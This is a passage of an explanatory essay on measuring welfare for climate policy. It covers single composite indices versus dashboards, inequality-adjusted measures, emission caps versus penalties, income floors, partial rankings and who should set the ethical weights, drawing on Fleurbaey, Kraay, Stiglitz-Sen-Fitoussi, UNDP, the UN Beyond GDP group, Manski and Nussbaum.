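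These models use projections of population, consumption, climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions in each region. They can show how a policy divides the burden between India and the United States, but they treat everyone within a region as having the same consumption. The sufficientarian rule, for example, checks whether a region's average consumption is above the poverty line, but millions of people there can live below the line even when the average is above it. The Gini coefficient in the egalitarian rule also weights each region equally, so Austria affects it as much as India does.

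## Whether to use one number, several numbers or fixed limits

A planner who runs a climate model under four ethical rules can get four different recommendations but can carry out only one. Economists have long argued over whether to settle such conflicts in advance with a single score or to report several indicators side by side on a dashboard.

### What a single number is good for

Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, argues that officials who use a dashboard end up constructing a single score anyway. If their decisions are consistent, they reflect a ranking of outcomes, which a numerical function can represent. Writing the function down at least lets other people criticise it.

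Inconsistent decisions waste money, which is a problem even for people who dislike putting a price on nature. Suppose a ministry approves a plan that cuts emissions by a million tonnes for 150 million dollars, and rejects another that would cut just as much for 60 million. Swapping the two would save 90 million dollars and leave emissions the same. A ministry that applied one carbon price to both plans would not approve the more expensive one and reject the other.

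A program that searches for the best policy also needs a ranking. Without one, it can find all the policies that no other policy beats on every goal, as the JUSTICE modellers did, but somebody then has to choose among them.

The other main argument for one number is that it can compete with GDP for attention. In *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025) counted how often different terms appear in academic papers, development bank documents and Google's collection of books.

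| Search term | Academic papers | Bank documents | Books, uses per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 61,493 | 15,492 | 36.11 |
| Atkinson index | 744 | 122 | 0.49 |
| Sen index | 258 | 70 | 0.12 |

In every column, the count for average income is more than 70 times the next highest. The counts probably exaggerate the gap, since "average income" is an everyday phrase and an economist can multiply income by one minus the Gini coefficient without calling the result a Sen index. But measures that take inequality into account are clearly rare, and Kraay and colleagues suspect that this is partly because such measures are hard to explain.

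Their alternative is the "welfare gap", the average factor by which incomes must be multiplied to reach a reference level. With a reference level of 40, the factors for the five people are 4, 2, 1.33, 1 and 0.4, and the average is 1.75. The World Bank has adopted this measure with a reference level of 25 dollars a day, which shows that a number reflecting inequality can be used officially.

Simplicity has a price, though. Kraay and colleagues prove that no welfare measure can have all three of these properties:

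- Its units are units of income.
- A country's score is the population-weighted average of its regions' scores.
- Every transfer from a richer to a poorer person that keeps their order improves the score.

The welfare gap lacks the first property, and income times equality lacks the second. If the two poorest of the five people live in the north and the other three in the south, output times the plain equality index is 25 in the north and 123 in the south. For the whole country it is 120, less than for the south alone, because it also reflects the gap between north and south. A minister couldn't use the national figure to say how much each region contributed.

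GDP also has the advantage of being published every quarter, and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP traces part of GDP's influence to this. Several of the group's own indicators arrive two to four years late, and a headline number built from them would be just as late, whatever its formula.

### Keeping present well-being apart from sustainability

The best-known case against a single number comes from a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which the French president Nicolas Sarkozy set up in 2008. Its 2009 report recommended measuring people's present well-being separately from sustainability, or whether that well-being can last. The commission compared the two to a car's speed and the petrol left in its tank. A driver needs to know both, and a meter that added them together would be useless.

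Sustainability depends on what people leave behind, including machines, skills, forests and a stable climate, and a country can achieve high present well-being by running these down. UNDP's *Towards a new generation of human development metrics for the Anthropocene* (2020) adds that assessing sustainability requires deciding what to sustain and forecasting what will matter to future people. A score that combines present well-being and sustainability therefore mixes things statisticians can observe with things they have to predict.

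*Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, calls the failure to link well-being and sustainability the report's weakest feature. The car comparison proves less than it seems to. A driver who slows down to make the petrol last is weighing speed against fuel. Adding kilometres per hour to litres is pointless, but the driver can use both figures to estimate whether and when the car will arrive, which is what the driver wants to know.

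The commission allowed for summary measures by asking statistical offices to provide the data for several indexes, but it complained that the people who build them seldom justify the ethical implications of their weights. The chairs of a later group went further, saying in recommendations published by the OECD that no single metric will ever measure a country's health well, even its economic health alone.

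UNDP publishes both an index and a dashboard, and one of its examples shows why the index isn't enough. Two countries score 0.55 on the Human Development Index (HDI) adjusted for planetary pressures. One has an HDI of 0.55 and puts no pressure on the planet. The other has an HDI of 0.85 and loses about a third of it to the adjustment for emissions and material use. The first country needs schools and clinics and the second needs cleaner production, but readers can't tell that from the adjusted score alone.

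Adding goals to an index also reduces the effect of each existing goal. UNDP gives this as a reason for limiting the HDI to health, education and income. In a geometric mean of three equally weighted components, a 10 percent improvement in one raises the index by 3.2 percent. With ten components, the same improvement raises it by only 1 percent.

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP took almost half of its 31 indicators from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which means many countries already collect the data. The 31 include the Gini coefficient and greenhouse gas emissions. The group also described two possible headline numbers but endorsed neither.

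The first adjusts average disposable income for inequality, relative to the median country in a base year. If the group used one minus the Gini coefficient and the median Gini was 0.35, the adjustment would raise the income of a country at 0.25 by 15 percent and lower the income of a country at 0.45 by 15 percent. Countries would rank the same as they do on average income times equality, because every country's score is divided by the same constant.

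The second option also lowers the score of countries that fall short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health or environmental quality. This is similar to the three-factor product, but with a median benchmark, a country with dirty air would receive no penalty if half of all countries had dirtier air.

According to the UN (2026), some governments want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single composite index. Talks resumed on 10 November 2026 and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the expert group's report and found that the most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators, though some commentators warned that a single figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP.

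### An index for each school of thought

Fleurbaey thinks there is no need to choose between an index and a dashboard. If an index falls, people will want to know why, so it needs a table of its components. The European Commission's pilot system already has both, according to Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues. Fleurbaey's more unusual proposal is to publish several indices, because people disagree about how to compare one person's situation with another's and how much priority to give the worse off.

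He would give an index to each of four schools: egalitarians, libertarians, meritocrats and utilitarians. In a simple libertarian version, people fully deserve their market income, and the index measures their position by the share of that income they have after taxes and benefits. Suppose a tax moves 10 units from the richest of the five people to the poorest.

| Index | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
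| Output × plain equality index | 120 | 136 |
| Lowest income | 10 | 20 |
| Lowest ratio of disposable to market income | 1 | 0.9 |

The tax improves the outcome by the first two measures and worsens it by the third, under which the richest person is now the worst off. Publishing all three shows that the dispute is about what people deserve, since everyone agrees on the incomes.

A government with several indices can still advertise whichever one has risen. Somebody must also decide which schools of thought get an index. Fleurbaey limits the list to "reasonable" views, which excludes inconsistent ones and those based on principles such as racism. Few people would object to those exclusions, but other cases will be harder. A program that maximises a score can't pursue four conflicting scores at once, so his proposal suits public debate better than it suits a simulated government.

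### What a cap does that a penalty doesn't

A planner can also leave emissions out of the score and cap them instead, maximising output times equality among the policies that stay within the cap. A cap differs most clearly from a penalty when nobody knows in advance how much it will cost to reduce emissions.

Suppose a country has an output of 10,000 and emits 100 units. With c = 0.0004, the exponential penalty implies a carbon price of about 4. The first unit costs almost nothing to cut, and each further unit costs 0.1 more than the one before. The table shows the results if costs are as expected and if they are twice as high.

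| | Costs as expected | Costs twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty: emissions | 60 | 80 |
| Penalty: cost of the last unit cut | 4 | 4 |
| Penalty: total cost | 80 | 40 |
| Cap: emissions | 60 | 60 |
| Cap: cost of the last unit cut | 4 | 8 |
| Cap: total cost | 80 | 160 |

The cap guarantees the level of emissions at an uncertain cost, while the penalty limits the cost per unit but lets emissions vary. Weitzman showed in 1974 that the better choice depends on how quickly the harm from each further unit rises. If it rises steeply near some threshold, the cap is safer because missing the target is dangerous. If every unit does about the same harm, the penalty is better because it avoids paying 8 to prevent harm worth 4. Within a single year, each unit of carbon dioxide does about the same harm, since a year's emissions add little to the stock in the air. Over a century of emissions, the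 harm from each further unit may rise steeply.

Under a cap, higher output also cannot make up for emissions above the limit, as it can under the exponential penalty. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants this kind of protection. It warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which gains in machinery or skills hide damage to nature, and it names respect for planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which humanity can live safely, as a founding principle. Its indicators include total emissions but set no limit on them.

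The objection to an absolute limit is that it rules out even a small breach, whatever the benefits. With a cap of 60, a planner must reject a policy that leads to emissions of 60.1, even if it would double the income of every poor household. The rule ranks 60.1 no higher than 600, because it excludes both. It also gives no credit for reducing emissions below the cap, for example from 60 to 30.

This is a practical problem for programs that learn by trial and error. If the score is zero everywhere above the cap, a program that starts at 100 gets no signal that 90 is an improvement. One common solution is to keep a penalty but raise c while emissions are above the cap and lower it when they are below. The planner then chooses the cap rather than c, which in the example would settle at about 0.0004 if costs were as expected and 0.0008 if they doubled.

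Real markets also put a price on breaches. The European Union fines a firm 100 euros, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne it emits without an allowance. The firm must still hand in the missing allowance later, which protects the cap. The emissions penalty in the three-factor product is similar to the fine, but the product doesn't require anyone to make up the shortfall.

A global cap also has to be divided among countries. UNDP decided against setting limits for each country because they would always be "ultimately arbitrary" and would ignore differences in historical responsibility and resources. A planner who uses a penalty doesn't have to state each country's share, but still has to decide whether a tonne of emissions should carry the same penalty everywhere.

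### Income floors and strict priorities

An income floor is a fixed limit, like a cap, but it sets a minimum. The planner maximises output among the policies that leave nobody with an income below, say, 15. In experiments in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree on a rule for distributing income. Most groups chose to maximise average income subject to a floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income. The groups also had to agree on how high the floor should be, so they still had to weigh the incomes of the poor against the average.

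A floor gives no guidance when a society can't reach it. If five people have a total income of 60, the poorest can get at most 12. A planner with a strict floor of 15 then has no acceptable policy, and no reason to choose 12 for everyone over 60 for one person and nothing for the rest. A rule that minimises the shortfall below 15 would rank the equal division higher, but it is no longer a simple limit.

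In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) observes that philosophers often favour strict priorities, under which society first excludes policies that violate some principle and only then compares the consequences of the rest. In an earlier draft, he adds that this works only if people say which principle comes first when two of them conflict. He gives the example of a committee of the US National Academies, which treated net-zero emissions by mid-century as a constraint and then listed equity, employment, health and public engagement as goals, without saying what to do if those goals conflicted. With a cap on emissions, a planner still has to weigh the other goals against each other.

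Strict priorities are also an exception to Fleurbaey's claim that a number can represent any consistent set of decisions. Suppose a planner always prefers lower emissions and considers output only to break ties. These decisions are consistent, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical function can represent them if both quantities can vary continuously. The exception matters more in theory than in practice, since such a planner would give up a country's entire output to prevent one gram of emissions.

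### Whether every value fits on one scale

Manski complains that philosophers tend to call policies just or unjust without allowing for degrees. Brian Barry was an exception. In *Political Argument* (1965), he argued that someone with several basic principles can choose rationally even if the principles don't all derive from a single one. He drew equity and efficiency as the two axes of a graph, with indifference curves joining the combinations that a person considers equally good. The person then picks the available combination on the highest curve.

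Barry's argument supports trading equality against output without treating them as the same thing. The product formula gives one particular set of indifference curves, on which an output of 200 with an equality index of 0.5 is as good as an output of 125 with an index of 0.8. Somebody who accepts both principles could draw different curves, so Barry's defence of trade-offs doesn't favour the product over other formulas.

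Some philosophers doubt that people can draw complete curves. Suppose a country can either preserve a forest that is sacred to some of its citizens or replace it with a mine whose revenue would pay for a hospital. An official who has thought hard about the choice believes neither option is better. If the two were exactly equal, another thousand dollars of revenue would make the mine the better choice, but most people in the official's position would still be undecided after that increase. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took this pattern as the mark of values that can't be compared.

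Others reply that one option may be better even though the official doesn't know which, or that "better" is vague in such cases. The official can respond in much the same way on any of these views, by using a range of weights and ranking two options only when every weight in the range gives the same answer. Sen has long defended partial rankings of this kind. The table applies a partial ranking to policies that raise every income and add 5 units of excess emissions, for a planner who thinks c lies between 0.01 and 0.03.

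| Rise in every income | Change in score, c = 0.01 | Change in score, c = 0.03 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −1% | −10% | Reject |
| 10% | +5% | −5% | Undecided |
| 20% | +14% | +3% | Accept |

The planner can settle two of the three cases without choosing an exact value of c. This counts against the claim that planners need a complete ranking before they can decide anything.

But undecided cases can let a careless planner end up worse off than at the start. Suppose the planner adopts the policy with the 10 percent rise, which the partial ranking permits. Later someone proposes to undo the extra emissions, leaving incomes 1 percent below where they started. The partial ranking doesn't decide between that proposal and the current situation either, so the planner may accept it. Emissions are then back at their original level and everyone is 1 percent poorer, which is worse than the starting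 point for every value of c. A planner can avoid this by keeping track of past choices and refusing any option that is clearly worse than one already given up. Ranking policies by a single number avoids the problem without that record.

### Choices in which every option wrongs someone

Martha Nussbaum's objection applies even when a planner can rank every option. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), she distinguishes asking what to do from asking whether any available option is free of serious wrongdoing. Weighing costs and benefits can help answer the first question, but the best option may still violate somebody's basic rights.

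A score can't easily record this. If every option wrongs someone equally badly, subtracting the same penalty from each leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking doesn't show that the winning option wrongs anyone. Yet the people wronged may be owed an apology or compensation that they wouldn't be owed for an ordinary loss. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP makes the related point that torture and forced disappearances can't meaningfully be reduced to metrics, and that human rights indicators need legal and institutional safeguards alongside them.

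Nussbaum also thinks that asking the second question leads people to look for better options. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she describes poor parents in India who had to choose between sending a child to school and having the child work so the family could eat. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and free midday meals worth more than the child's lost wages, so parents no longer had to make that choice.

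A planner who maximises a score over a fixed list of options has no reason to ask why all of them are bad. A defender of scores can reply that a good planner would still have found Kerala's programme, because it would raise output, equality or both in the long run, but that is true only if the programme is on the list.

### Who may set the weights

Samuelson thought that economists could study the consequences of different value judgments "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". On this view, society supplies the weights and the economist works out what follows. But Manski points out that society has never stated its welfare function. The US Constitution refers to the "general Welfare" twice without defining it. So economists have to guess, and they often choose functions that are easy to work with. Manski also warns that some choose a function because it justifies the policy they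 already favour.

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP compares several ways to weight indicators. Statistical methods derive weights from patterns in the data, such as which indicators rise and fall together, but these don't show what matters to people. Equal weights are easy to explain but essentially arbitrary. Expert panels and public consultations make the value judgments explicit, though the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers phrase the questions. Weights can also be based on people's own preferences, but these are hard to measure.

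Preferences can also introduce an unintended value judgment. Manski discusses a review of criminal justice research that measures benefits by what people would pay for them. Because rich people can pay more, this method can justify moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. A carbon penalty based on willingness to pay would also give extra weight to the rich, even if the planner multiplied it by an equality index designed to do the opposite.

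Voting gives each person equal influence, and it can work well for choosing a single weight. Suppose three citizens want c to be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and each prefers values closer to their own choice. A majority then prefers 0.02, the median, to any alternative. The average would be 0.027, but the third citizen could raise it by claiming to want 0.2, whereas exaggerating wouldn't change the median. If citizens must also choose an exponent for the equality index, usually no pair of values beats every other pair, and the outcome can depend on the order of the votes.

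In the earlier draft, Manski points out that people may also disagree about how to combine their preferences. Some may want a majority vote, while others may want to give more weight to the views of those with the most at stake. No formula can settle that dispute without assuming an answer to it, so in practice a constitution or legislature has to set a procedure that people accept even when they dislike the result.

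Many of the people who will bear the harm from today's emissions haven't been born, so no such procedure gives them a vote. Today's voters will set c high enough to protect these people only if they care about them. A cap written into a constitution or treaty can protect later generations from a future majority that cares less, but today's voters or their representatives still have to adopt it.
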